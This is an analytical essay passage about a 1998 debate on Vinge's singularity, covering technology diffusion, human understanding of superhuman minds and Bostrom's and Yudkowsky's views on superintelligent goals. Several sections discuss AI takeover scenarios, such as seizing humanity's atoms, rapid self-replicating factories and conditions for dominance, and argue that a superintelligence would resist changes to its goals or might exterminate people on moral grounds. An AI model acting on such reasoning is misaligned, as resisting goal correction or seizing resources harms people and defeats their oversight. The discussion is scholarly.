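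He had sketched this mathematically some months earlier, in a list post that Hanson quoted in February 1998. Sandberg imagined N groups, each with a level of technology Y that grows exponentially while some of it spreads to the others:

Y′ₙ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

Here k is the rate at which each group advances by itself, and l measures how easily technology spreads. If m is 1, the second term pulls every group towards the average at the rate lN. The average then grows at the rate k, and the gap between any two groups grows at the rate k − lN. Suppose that a leader starts at 200 and a follower at 100, and that k is 5 percent a year. After fifty years they stand as follows:

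| Rate of diffusion (lN) | Leader | Follower | Gap | Leader's level divided by follower's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2,436 | 1,218 | 1,218 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 2,051 | 1,603 | 448 | 1.28 |
| 7% | 1,846 | 1,809 | 37 | 1.02 |

When he wrote the post, Sandberg doubted that equalising forces would keep the differences finite. In this model, the absolute gap does grow without limit whenever k is greater than lN. But the leader's relative advantage shrinks at any positive rate of diffusion. That result requires every group to have the same constant k. If a group's growth rate rises with its own level of technology, as Yudkowsky expected of a self-improving AI, even a small relative lead widens once growth is faster than diffusion.

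In his symposium comment, Sandberg left the question open. He observed that the number of people who use a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts and rich novelty seekers adopt it first, then the number of users rises exponentially, and finally levels off when most people have it. Swedes still called the mobile phone "yuppie-nalle" (yuppie's teddy bear), a name from the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and it no longer showed status. Sandberg thought adoption was speeding up in general.

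Faster adoption does not guarantee that people keep up, because new technologies may also appear faster. If a technology takes ten years to reach most people and a better one appears every five years, most people are two generations behind. If adoption speeds up to five years but a better technology appears every year, they are five generations behind. Sandberg warned that one has to compare the two speeds, but he had no figures for how quickly new technologies appear.

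Sandberg was partly responding to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had argued in a 1997 book that technology systematically widens the differences between people. Sandberg doubted much of Dyson's argument but agreed that anyone who gains an advantage from a new technology is more likely to get the next one early. Rich countries could also better afford the scientists and engineers who would make growth even faster. But he thought critics who feared a genetic upper class had ignored how technology spreads, since gene therapy would create lasting differences only if it took much longer than a human generation to spread.

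### Comparative advantage and the size of the leading group

Trade is one way technology spreads, and Sandberg thought even a very advanced group would have reason to trade with a backward one, because of the law of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 10 repairs, while a person can produce one design or carry out one repair. The superintelligence is better at both, but it gives up 100 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If it trades the person 10 designs for a repair, both gain.

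The law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that a person earns enough to live on, and it assumes that both sides keep what they own. In 1999, Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, raised the second problem on the mailing list. He thought that superintelligences seeking control of the materials they were built from would spread and grind up humanity "for spare atoms". Sandberg (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, had answered by asking about the law. But a superintelligence strong enough to take a person's land and materials might gain more by doing so than by trading.

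Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, and a project may need experts from many fields. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of fields. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A small group could hire all the experts it lacks only by becoming a large one. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to sustain development indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

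This estimate is reasonable for people, who take decades to train and can master only a few fields each. A group of AIs could copy an expert as soon as it had trained one, so a single company with enough computers might have as many specialists as a small nation. Sandberg acknowledged that he had made few assumptions about enhanced intelligence, which could speed up growth and diffusion.

He then set out what a technology would have to do to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else:

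- No other technology can stop it, including simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing the same technology or a rival to it.
- The owner can detect such attempts.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test, since the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably fail it too, because there would be earlier research, prototypes and competing groups. The analogy is imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might help its owner find secret laboratories and extend its lead. Still, Sandberg's conditions show that dominance requires much more than being first. Vinge had said in the 1997 interview that More later quoted that such technologies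 give "immediate and enormous advantages" to the groups that develop them, but an advantage can be enormous without meeting all four conditions.

In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge accepted that diffusion would be uneven but expected geography to matter much less. Something like a third world might exist throughout the rich countries, "perhaps even city block by city block", with acute social strains. Advanced regions had sometimes fallen behind because they did not want to scrap obsolete equipment, while latecomers could start with the best. Vinge expected this to stop, because new "throw-away" infrastructure would be so superior and easy to install that even the owners of the old systems would have to switch.

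This is plausible for software but much less so for power lines, factories and housing. It also leaves out part of the delay More described. Office computers were fairly easy to buy and install, but companies still needed decades to reorganise their work around them.

Vinge named two signs that a singularity was under way. The most effective research organisations would no longer have a serious shortage of scientists and engineers, and people would lose their jobs to machines permanently, without new kinds of work replacing the old. The first sign bears on Sandberg's question because, if research no longer depends on scarce experts, the smallest group able to sustain development may be far smaller than a nation.

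### Benford's resistive term

Benford thought that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity. In a short comment that Nielsen quoted in full on the list, he began by claiming that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. A resistive term represents drag in an equation, and Benford meant that nothing works perfectly. Breakdowns and power failures would interrupt any group that tried to leave the rest of humanity behind. Its members would also have to protect themselves from others' envy, and they would still have to deal with everyone else to command physical power.

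As mathematics, the claim holds only for some kinds of drag. Let x be the level of technology, starting at 1, and count time in decades. In the first equation below there is no drag, so x grows faster the larger it gets and becomes infinite in finite time. The other two add drag:

| Equation | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| x′ = x² | x becomes infinite after 10 years |
| x′ = x² − 0.5x | x becomes infinite after about 14 years |
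| x′ = x² − 0.01x³ | x reaches 50 after about 10 years and levels off at 100 |

Drag only delays the infinite result if it grows more slowly than the force behind progress, but sets a limit if it grows faster. Even in the third equation, though, technology improves fiftyfold in about the time it would otherwise have taken to become infinite, with most of the rise near the end. People living through it would hardly notice that the curve was not a true singularity.

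Vinge was curious how the drag would appear in practice, and thought some barriers that seem immutable might be misconceptions. He disagreed only about dependence, finding it plausible that "the transcendent critters would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on those who stayed behind.

The obstacles that More and Benford described, such as money, partners and hostile neighbours, mostly delay change. Suppose that a superintelligence starts with one automated factory and needs a million, which takes about 20 doublings. If a factory takes a year to build a copy of itself, the superintelligence needs 20 years. If copying takes a month, it needs 20 months, and if it takes a week, 20 weeks. During that time it needs suppliers, electricity and permission, or at least no active opposition. Afterwards it needs very little from anyone else. The speed of light, the available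 energy and the time that physical processes take can limit change, but those limits may lie far beyond anything people have built.

Yudkowsky was less patient with this objection. In a biblical-style parody of the debate, which Hanson included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he suggested that each participant saw the singularity in terms of his own profession. Science-fiction writers had watched inadequate funding ruin the space program, so they predicted that superintelligences would be "laid low by lack of infrastructure". This may explain why Benford thought of the objection, but it does not answer it.

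### Which trends to extrapolate

Chislenko learned about the idea in the early 1970s from his father, Leonid, a theoretical biologist. Leonid drew a graph of the complexity of systems in the universe, from galaxies to life to technology. The doubling periods fell along a straight line that reached the axis in 2030. The graph greatly excited Chislenko, but by 1998 he no longer believed in a single moment when development would become infinitely fast or break unpredictably.

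Chislenko had come to distrust the choice of indicator. People had first plotted population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space. The first two curves had slowed, and attention had moved from space to computer memory and speed before the third could slow too. He wrote that extending a trend without understanding what drives it was only "a mental exercise", and recalled calculating when his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy's height kept doubling every five years.

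Vinge had made an exception for computing because of its plausible link with superhuman intelligence, but Chislenko disputed that link too. If researchers can model the intelligence of a small insect now, and in forty years have a million times more memory and speed, he wrote, "All we'll get is a lot of very fast insects." Vinge's own example of a speeded-up dog made this point hard for him to dispute. Chislenko argued that either slow humans or automated evolution would have to design anything better. He expected evolution to be too slow for some purposes, such as controlling spacecraft, and too risky for others, such as running nuclear power plants.

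Chislenko was right that hardware is not enough, but he understated what it contributes. With a million times the computing power, a researcher can test a million designs in the time that one used to take, or train a far larger network. Modern neural networks improved partly in this way, though they also needed better methods, as he argued.

Like Sandberg, he thought that each resource mattered only for a while. Sandberg's example was population, which stopped growing exponentially as people came to expect their children to survive and began to have fewer. He also imagined that chipmakers might reach the limits of their technology around 2020, ten years before nanotechnology was ready. Demand for computing might then weaken, or it might push the industry in another direction, such as using many processors in parallel. Chipmakers did later turn to parallel processors, so computing kept advancing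 even though one trend slowed.

McCluskey argued that most people imagine the future as a straight line. He credited the idea of a singularity with moving them towards an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. But he wanted to rename the concept because he thought the word's mathematical associations tempted people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a square wave, which jumps from one level to another at once.

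A new name would not have settled how steep the curve is. An S-curve that takes thirty years to climb is More's Surge, and the same smooth curve compressed into thirty days is Vinge's hard takeoff. So the disagreement about whether change would be continuous is largely about how fast it would be relative to how quickly people and institutions can respond.

### What More and Sandberg wrote later

More explained his view at greater length to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). He now counted the Surge as one kind of singularity, a short "phase transition" from the human condition to a posthuman one. He thought people could be at different stages of it at the same time, and that they were fairly likely to achieve very long lives before superintelligence. His best guess for the transition was around the middle of the century, not before 2020 and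 probably not after 2100. He complained that most forecasters ignored economics, politics and culture, and argued that practice tends to lag behind technology.

Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the underlying trends. He explained why with a simple model in which computing power is proportional to knowledge and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He thought the real trend was faster still, because the doubling time for computers had fallen from three years to one over the century. He found the Surge compatible with his figures and wrote that growth becomes explosive after "the knee of the curve". But an exponential curve has no knee, because it doubles in the same time everywhere and the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. A steady trend in computing is also no answer to More's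 complaint about how long people take to make use of computers.

More later became less sure that a Surge would continue to the end. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quoted him as expecting one that "might trail off, might slow down", or perhaps a series of them. In 2025, he published the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. A reader of the second objected that American productivity had grown by 110 percent from 1950 to 1985 (about 2.1 percent a year) but by only 79 percent from 1985 to 2020 (about 1.7 percent a year). More, who appears to have written the reply, agreed that economic growth was not speeding up and saw no sign yet that AI had changed this. He added that many believers in a singularity expect a break in the trend, so its past course does not refute them.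 A Surge can be defended in the same way, provided that it has not yet begun.

In January 1999 Sandberg was still uncommitted, counting himself among those who did not think the singularity inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it. Ten years later, after reviewing the mathematical models, Sandberg found that even small increasing returns, where each addition to knowledge raises the rate of growth, tend to produce radical growth. This can take a long time. In the model X′ = gX^φ, where X is knowledge and growth starts at 3 percent a year, knowledge becomes infinite after 67 years if φ is 1.5 but after 333 years if φ is 1.1. Sandberg thought extremely rapid growth would also become likely if people could copy mental capital, as they could with AI or uploads.

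## Whether people could understand superhuman minds

Vinge's claim that progress would become less understandable does not depend on how fast progress happens. His strongest version, in phrases that Hanson collected in his comment, was that people would be to posthumans as goldfish are to people, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. This claim drew the most criticism in the symposium. Vinge found that interesting because in earlier conversations most people had doubted that machines would even reach the human level.

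Vinge thought posthumans might differ from people in more than intelligence. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and each has one separate mind for life. Posthumans might communicate at very different rates, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness. Vinge thought that even good and evil might not make sense without isolated, unchanging minds.

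### Is abstract thought a threshold?

Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything in the abstract. Animals have impressive specific skills but can barely generalise from their experiences or pass them on. People have general language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. If people are general in this sense, they could still study a superhuman mind that was far ahead of them. Hanson added that people already had sciences of mind to study it with, and that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

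This explains why goldfish fail, but it doesn't prove that abstract thought is the last threshold. A goldfish could not have guessed that abstraction existed, and people might be equally unable to guess what comes next. Hanson granted that the best understanding of new minds might need concepts nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to people. Since Vinge had no evidence of a further threshold either, Hanson's view is the more reasonable default.

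One of his examples is weak, though. He wrote that some really stupid computer intelligences can understand almost anything people explain to them in enough detail. But a computer given enough detail to calculate a rocket's path may get the right answer without being able to explain why a rocket needs fuel. If that counts as understanding, people can probably understand superhuman minds, but Vinge expected people to lack a different kind of understanding.

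Hanson argued about this on the email list in July, before the debate. List member James Ganong thought the closest comparison was children trying to understand adults, and concluded that nobody could yet say anything meaningful about posthumans. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that understanding adults is a child's full-time job and nearly all children succeed at it, so people who put in enough time might come to understand posthumans. But children succeed partly because their brains grow into adult brains, so the comparison is much more encouraging for people who can enhance themselves than for those who can't.

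Eugene Leitl, whom Hanson had also invited to comment, thought incomprehensibility was part of the definition of a godlike being. He said that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between wind-up toys and incomprehensible beings, and asked why anyone should believe that there would ever be gods as Leitl defined them. In chess, for example, a beginner can't predict a champion's next move, but she knows what the champion is trying to do and who will win.

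Hanson also argued that although an individual can handle only so much complexity, groups already understand things that no member does and manage systems that no single person could. He thought the typical future individual might be simpler than a human, in which case humans would be better placed than most to understand the systems around them.

Groups can work on a problem too large for one person by dividing it into parts that one person can understand. Aircraft designers keep the engines and the electronics fairly independent, so a specialist in one needs to know little about the other. A superhuman designer would not need to keep parts independent. If a machine has 1,000 parts and each affects all the others, there are 499,500 pairs to consider, and nobody can master one part without studying the other 999. Groups also often manage systems they do not understand well, such as national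 economies, by trial and error.

### The argument from universal computation

Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out the steps of any other computing machine, given a description of it. Such a machine is called universal. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory, and so is a person with enough paper and time. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, no step-by-step procedure can compute anything that a universal machine cannot.

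Sullivan pointed out that people who expect superhuman AI already assume that a computer can do whatever a brain does. He found it slightly incoherent to add that the AI could become something people are intrinsically unable to understand. "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," he wrote.

In his comment, Sullivan compared the gap between people and superhumans to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought belief in such a difference above the human level was purely a matter of faith. He pictured human knowledge as a branching tree inside a square that contains all truths. A superhuman might be born finding the whole tree obvious, as people may find the number line obvious because their brains have neurons arranged like one. It could then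 quickly explore several more layers of branches, but a broad-minded person with enough time could well follow. Sullivan admitted that if he was wrong, he might never know it.

The computer science is sound, but universality is a very weak requirement. A programmable pocket calculator with unlimited extra memory also meets it, and nobody expects it to understand economics. Carrying out the steps of a mind is also different from understanding it. Someone who works through a chess program by hand will produce excellent moves without learning why they are good.

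### Understanding in principle and in practice

Sullivan's argument also assumes unlimited time and memory. He acknowledged the memory problem, which paper and disks partly solve, but the time problem is harder. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 63 years without sleep to repeat one second of its work.

Sullivan partly conceded this in July, when he wrote that a detailed understanding of a superhuman mind "might be obsolete when it came". His example was an 8086, a slow processor from the 1970s, trying to break the codes of a far more advanced chip that changes its keys every day. If each key takes a year to break, the 8086 can decode messages only a year or more after they were sent.

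Understanding something late can still be useful if the subject has not changed in the meantime, and a good explanation can shorten the delay. Students learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians took generations to develop it. Suppose a superhuman thinks a million times as fast as a person, so that an hour of its thought equals 114 years of nonstop human thought. If a person can learn a result in a thousandth of the time a human would need to discover it, learning what the superhuman worked out in that hour would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. People could do that for a few important results but not for everything, because the superhuman would think for thousands more hours while they studied.

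Being able to understand something in principle is useful for matters that stay fixed, such as the laws of physics and perhaps a superhuman's basic goals. It would be almost useless in a conflict with a superhuman that keeps changing its tactics. A superhuman's explanations could help people understand faster, but only if it is willing to explain itself honestly.

### What insects know about people

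Finney (1998) objected to the common argument that trying to understand posthumans is hopeless because they would be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects probably do not understand anything, he argued, so their failure to understand people is no guide to what people could understand. To make the comparison fair, he lowered the standard from understanding to something insects do have, a working model of the world built into their instincts. He then asked whether this model predicts human behaviour at the level of detail that insects need.

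Finney thought insects do reasonably well at predicting the parts of human life that matter to them, even though they don't grasp its richness. Butterflies avoid large animals, including the people who try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived alongside people, often harming them. Finney concluded that people might similarly be able to predict some simple things about posthumans, without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

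This is a good reply to anyone who claims that people could know nothing at all, but it offers little comfort. Natural selection gave insects their models by killing enormous numbers of them, and roaches survive partly because they breed faster than people can kill them. A butterfly's instinct to flee from large animals is useless against insecticide or a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. People would have to get their model of posthumans right within a generation or so, and they want more from the future than the survival of their species.

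Bostrom accepted the goldfish comparison in one limited sense. If posthumans filled the universe with blissful experiences, people could know this and still have no idea what the bliss felt like. But he thought people might still usefully predict much of what posthumans do, for instance from the posthumans' values. Similarly, a biologist can predict where a bat will hunt without knowing what it is like to find moths by echo.

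### A superhuman with a human-sized self

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had only intuitions, and no decisive argument, against the idea that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. Several of these intuitions came from distributed systems, in which many connected computers share a task. He apologised for relying on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. The apology was appropriate, because anyone who uses claims about how a superhuman mind works to argue that nobody can understand it is already claiming to understand something about it.

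Vinge still supported the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no more intelligent than a person. People are already a bit like this, because self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in their minds. For example, someone who recognises a friend in a crowd has no idea how she did it. Vinge imagined a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good intuition, which would coordinate vast amounts of information outside its top-level consciousness.

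He described the creature in terms of Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, in which a mind consists of many simple agents that each do a small job. The superhuman's society of agents would be far more complicated than a person's. One agent at the top might make decisions based on what the lower ones sent up. That agent might not seem much deeper than a human, but the whole organisation would be more creative and competent than any human.

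Vinge called this situation "fairly imaginable", which brings him closer to Hanson. A person could talk to the agent at the top, learn what it wanted and perhaps sympathise with it. But its decisions might still be hard to understand. If someone asked why it had chosen one design over another, it might truthfully answer that it had a strong feeling, because the reasons would lie in processes that it could not inspect either. People could still check whether its hunches turned out well, as they do with experienced doctors, but a good record would give them a reason to trust its judgments without explaining them.

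### Minds that merge and divide

Vinge attached his essay *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* to his replies as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He had written it for a British science fiction convention in 1996. He argued that people fear the posthuman era because they picture evolution as a fight in which the losers die, and because they know how humans treat animals. He proposed two gentler models.

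The first was bacteria, which exchange genes directly, even between very different types, so a useful gene can outlast the bacterium in which it first appeared. Vinge compared them to a library of solutions built up over about four billion years. These solutions are why bacteria so often find a way around antibiotics. In his view, bacterial evolution is a competition in which "little is ever lost". Oxygen drove one group of bacteria from the open surface about two billion years ago, but they survive elsewhere, along with their genetic information.

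His second model was the business corporation. Corporations also compete mainly through knowledge, and when one fails, its people usually take what they know to another. Unlike bacteria, corporations can be any size, form hierarchies, and grow, merge or split.

Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. The boundaries between minds would depend on how fast the nodes could communicate, so a node with a slow connection might have its own identity until the connection improved. Many nodes could join to work on a very hard problem and later break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for work that required moving around. He found this world frightening because it undermined the idea of a persistent self, though he did not think it had to be cruel.

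The essay weakens the goldfish analogy in one respect, because Vinge described a world of merging minds in a few pages and readers can follow him. He had done something similar in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where each of the aliens called Tines is a pack of doglike animals that together form one person. Hanson cited the Tines as an example of the insight that careful speculation about minds can produce. Still, following a description of merging minds is much easier than predicting what they would do.

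The essay's reassurance that losers "continue to participate" is also doubtful. Bacteria die in vast numbers, and only some of their genetic information survives. Employees survive a bankruptcy because they have lives outside the company, but a mind that has merged completely into a larger one may have nothing outside it to return to. The reassurance depends on whether the survival of what the losers knew counts as their own survival.

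### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

The comparison with corporations gave Sullivan the idea that much of what people expected from the singularity had already happened. On 13 September he wrote that he had heard no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. He described Western civilisation as an ocean of minds connected by language, writing and prices, where large structures such as the American moon programme form and then dissolve when their work is done. A chief executive has only a human consciousness but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing".

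This is nearly the same as Vinge's creature with a human-sized self, and the chief executive is the agent at the top. Sullivan thought direct links between brains would be revolutionary for individuals but would change less above the human level, where the same process might become much more efficient. He also doubted that linked minds would be perfectly rational, because people who seem to speak faster than they think make all sorts of slips even though the parts of one brain are connected about as directly as possible.

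The example of companies supports Hanson's view that people can deal with systems too complex for any one person. But companies are superhuman mostly in how much knowledge they hold and how much they produce. The thinking in them is no faster than a person's, and somebody has to think of every idea and then say it or write it down, so an outsider can learn a great deal by questioning employees. A network of superhuman parts might include nobody a person could usefully question.

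### A horizon that recedes

All these arguments compare superhumans with people as they are now, but people might change too. Michael Lorrey, another list member, suggested on 16 September that the singularity was a horizon, not a destination. Approaching it would make people more intelligent and able to imagine more, so the horizon would recede. Lorrey drew a curve on which each observer, however advanced, considers himself "human" and those further along superhuman. The singularity was therefore "ALWAYS in the future". He thought the internet civilisation of 1998 was probably already incomprehensible to some people. Broderick joked that this was why they used "geek" and "nerd" as terms of worship.

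Chislenko had proposed a similar idea in his symposium comment. He preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, can be reached at many points and always stays out of reach. He thought most people had already reached the point where they could no longer follow events. Sullivan also thought that the people at the cutting edge, who kept revising their ideas, would be able to follow the change as it happened.

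People could keep understanding the most advanced minds only if they kept up with them. Suppose that people can understand minds up to ten times as advanced as their own, and that the leading minds start at the human level and double in ability every year. People who also double every year will always understand the leaders. Those who improve by 50 percent a year will stop understanding them after eight years, and those who do not improve at all will stop after a little over three. Lorrey accepted something like this, since he expected that groups who could not understand one another would live side by side, and that anyone too many software generations behind would become obsolete.

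Vinge replied on 19 September. He agreed that someone who became superhuman would see the event as a horizon, and he liked that the word suggested ongoing change. But he thought it sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, which the human mind's natural flexibility could accommodate. He expected that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

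Vinge's deeper objection was that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person throughout. He compared the change from human to superhuman to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change too large for that description. When he imagined distributed systems with processes of human power or greater, he saw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity". He had made a related point about immortality in his reply to Broderick, where he said he could imagine living for a thousand or even ten thousand years, but to live for a billion he would have to become something much greater than he was.

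This is a strong objection to Lorrey's version, in which the observer continues to think of himself as human. Chislenko had already addressed it, calling improvement beyond recognition "death forward" and advising people to drop the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. On that view, the horizon can recede for the process even if no person lasts throughout it. But someone who wants to know whether she will understand the future may not be satisfied to learn that a very different successor will.

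### What Vinge conceded

Hanson ended his comment by asking Vinge to disavow the "opaque wall" and to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what lay beyond it. Vinge did neither explicitly. He replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He also made a minimum claim, that superhumans would bring a kind of progress "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" compared with anything before it, and called this mild form "still very credible".

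On 7 September Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson granted that higher technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from people's. He also noted that Vinge had acknowledged that the self-aware parts of future minds might not be much larger than a person.

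Hanson's reading is accurate about what Vinge was prepared to defend, but it makes Vinge sound more persuaded than he was. Vinge had said in the same reply that his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He still held that view in a 2008 interview, which David Orban later published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said he was probably more firmly convinced than most people that nobody could see past the Singularity, and added that a goldfish could not understand the interview they were having.

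## Whether people could predict the world after superhuman AI

The debate often blurred the difference between understanding a mind and predicting its effects. Ancient astronomers could predict eclipses without knowing what the Sun was. Similarly, people might predict much of what posthumans would do even if they understood posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson argued that people could understand such minds, but that doesn't mean they could forecast events. Meteorologists understand storms fairly well but can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next month.

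In July 1998 Sullivan had distinguished a third ability, imagining what might happen. He wrote that nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. Sullivan thought Vinge feared that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Bostrom and Nielsen argued that people could both imagine the possibilities and judge which were more likely.

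### Superintelligence and nanotechnology

Bostrom accepted much of Vinge's picture. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), which he revised on the second-to-last day of the debate, he gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years. He meant a system that drastically outperforms the best humans in every way, including wisdom and social skills.

In his symposium comment he singled out superintelligence and mature nanotechnology as the two most important technologies, and he expected either to lead fairly soon to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build the nanomachines. Nanomachines could build computers more powerful than a brain, and developers could then try neural networks, genetic algorithms or, less promisingly, classical AI. His intuition was that with enough hardware this might take only a few years. If the software proved very hard,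 the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people, run at high speed. If uploading failed too, everyone would have to wait. (In the event, neural networks did not need nanotechnology.)

Bostrom thought that nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity and that it would take several years before nanomachines made most things. Vinge even expected progress as a whole to level off if nanotechnology came without superintelligence. Bostrom thought that if superintelligence came without nanotechnology, nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could still change very quickly, especially if one counts thoughts and experiences among them.

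Bostrom therefore found very fast change plausible, but he treated it separately from "unpredictability", his name for the claim that people can predict almost nothing beyond the singularity. A year earlier, he had pointed out on the list that if the singularity is defined as the point where prediction becomes meaningless, it won't occur for anyone who finds a meaningful prediction, however drastically the world is changing. He suggested calling that point "the horizon" instead.

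His main complaint was that Unpredictability implies that nothing can be known about the later world, so anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity rather than a bad one. This doesn't show that the claim is false, but it is awkward for Vinge, who thought that speculating about superhumans could be a matter of life and death.

### Forecasting from values

Bostrom thought that if several independent agents competed, people should be able to predict part of their behaviour using economic reasoning, though he suspected that there might be only one agent. He was more confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

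Bostrom argued in the 1997 paper that any civilisation would have reason to expand, because controlling more of the universe would let it have more of whatever it values and protect it from aggressive rivals. A single self-copying probe could start the process. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would take about a million years to cross the galaxy, plus the time spent building new ones.

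This conflicted with Vinge's earlier suggestion that people see no aliens because civilisations beyond their singularities are too weird to interact with. In his replies, Vinge did not press the idea, and he told Brin that self-destruction would explain the silence better.

The colonisation forecast is appealing because it barely depends on the superintelligence's goals, but Bostrom's paper also gives a reason to doubt it. He wrote that if there were a sound argument against indiscriminate colonisation, every superintelligence might discover it, and advanced civilisations might all show the same restraint. He thought this was less implausible than it first appeared.

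Bostrom proposed predicting the world in more detail by looking at the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence. He argued that, barring a serious mistake, the superintelligence will have its creators' values and won't change the most fundamental ones. Its technology will let it reshape the world to fit them. Each value therefore has an end state, which he called an attractor, containing as much as possible of whatever that value favours. He described the future as a number of "tracks", and once events are on one, they continue to its end. A forecaster therefore needs to know only which values many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears.

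Bostrom warned against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and choose a worthier purpose, because that is at most a law of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and his only difficulty was imagining why anybody would build it.

The comment offers little argument that goals persist, but the 1997 paper has one. Bostrom imagined an "autopotent" system, one with complete knowledge of and power over itself. If it solves physics problems because success brings pleasure, it will switch on the pleasure directly and stop doing physics. If it wants the solution itself, neither pleasure nor a false belief that it has succeeded will help, so it has no reason to tamper with itself. By the same reasoning, the bench builder would refuse to become a poet, because a poet would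 build fewer benches. This is a good argument that a superintelligence would try to keep a goal it already has, but it doesn't show that programmers could give it the goal they intended.

Bostrom acknowledged another limit. Even someone who knew the winning value might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter maximises it.

Similar values can also lead to very different tracks. Suppose that resources could support either a trillion minds with a happiness of 10 each or a million minds with a happiness of 100 each. A superintelligence that maximises total happiness will choose the trillion, while one that maximises average happiness will choose the million. Its creators might have described either goal as "making everyone happy". There may therefore be far more tracks than Bostrom hoped, and a rough idea of the creators' values may not be enough to tell the tracks apart.

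### Yudkowsky and moral truth

In 1998 Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a superintelligence keeps the goals it is given. He thought moral questions had true answers, which a superintelligence could find better than people could. He expected that if it found the singularity was evil, it would change course or shut itself down. If it exterminated people, its reasons would be so compelling that people would agree with it if they were intelligent enough to follow them. He admitted that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary.

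So he thought it dangerous to impose goals. A program told to "serve humans" might come to apply the word "humans" to robots and go on to serve them. He wanted the AI to start with no imposed goal. It would reason that some goal might be worth pursuing and that greater intelligence would help it find out which, so it would seek intelligence in the meantime. If its reasoning went badly wrong, it would no longer have a reason to pursue this provisional goal and would become inert.

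Yudkowsky defended this at more length in *Singularity Analysis*. He argued that a superintelligence would redesign itself many times, and that an arbitrary goal, once lost, would be gone for good because nothing supports it, whereas a mind can always rediscover a truth. He gave an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals are certain to win. He also cited people who replace the goals evolution gave them with their own.

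He did not assume that moral truth would favour humanity. He thought the outcome depended on whether superintelligences still needed atoms, whether they valued humans and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead." He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and, after full consideration, didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He thought humans could not comprehend the inner workings of such minds, but he was inclined to bet that their observable behaviour would follow a few simple rules. He had less hope for Bostrom's economic predictions, because he expected both game theory and evolution to vanish as foundations of society.

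The argument is weakest in its step from knowing a moral truth to acting on it. A bench builder could learn that benches are worthless and keep building them, because its choices depend on the number of benches, not on their worth. It could also check that each redesign preserves the goal. The human example also supports the argument less than it seems to. People who use contraception have not given up a goal of leaving descendants through reasoning, because most never had that goal. They have desires, such as for sex, that used to produce descendants.

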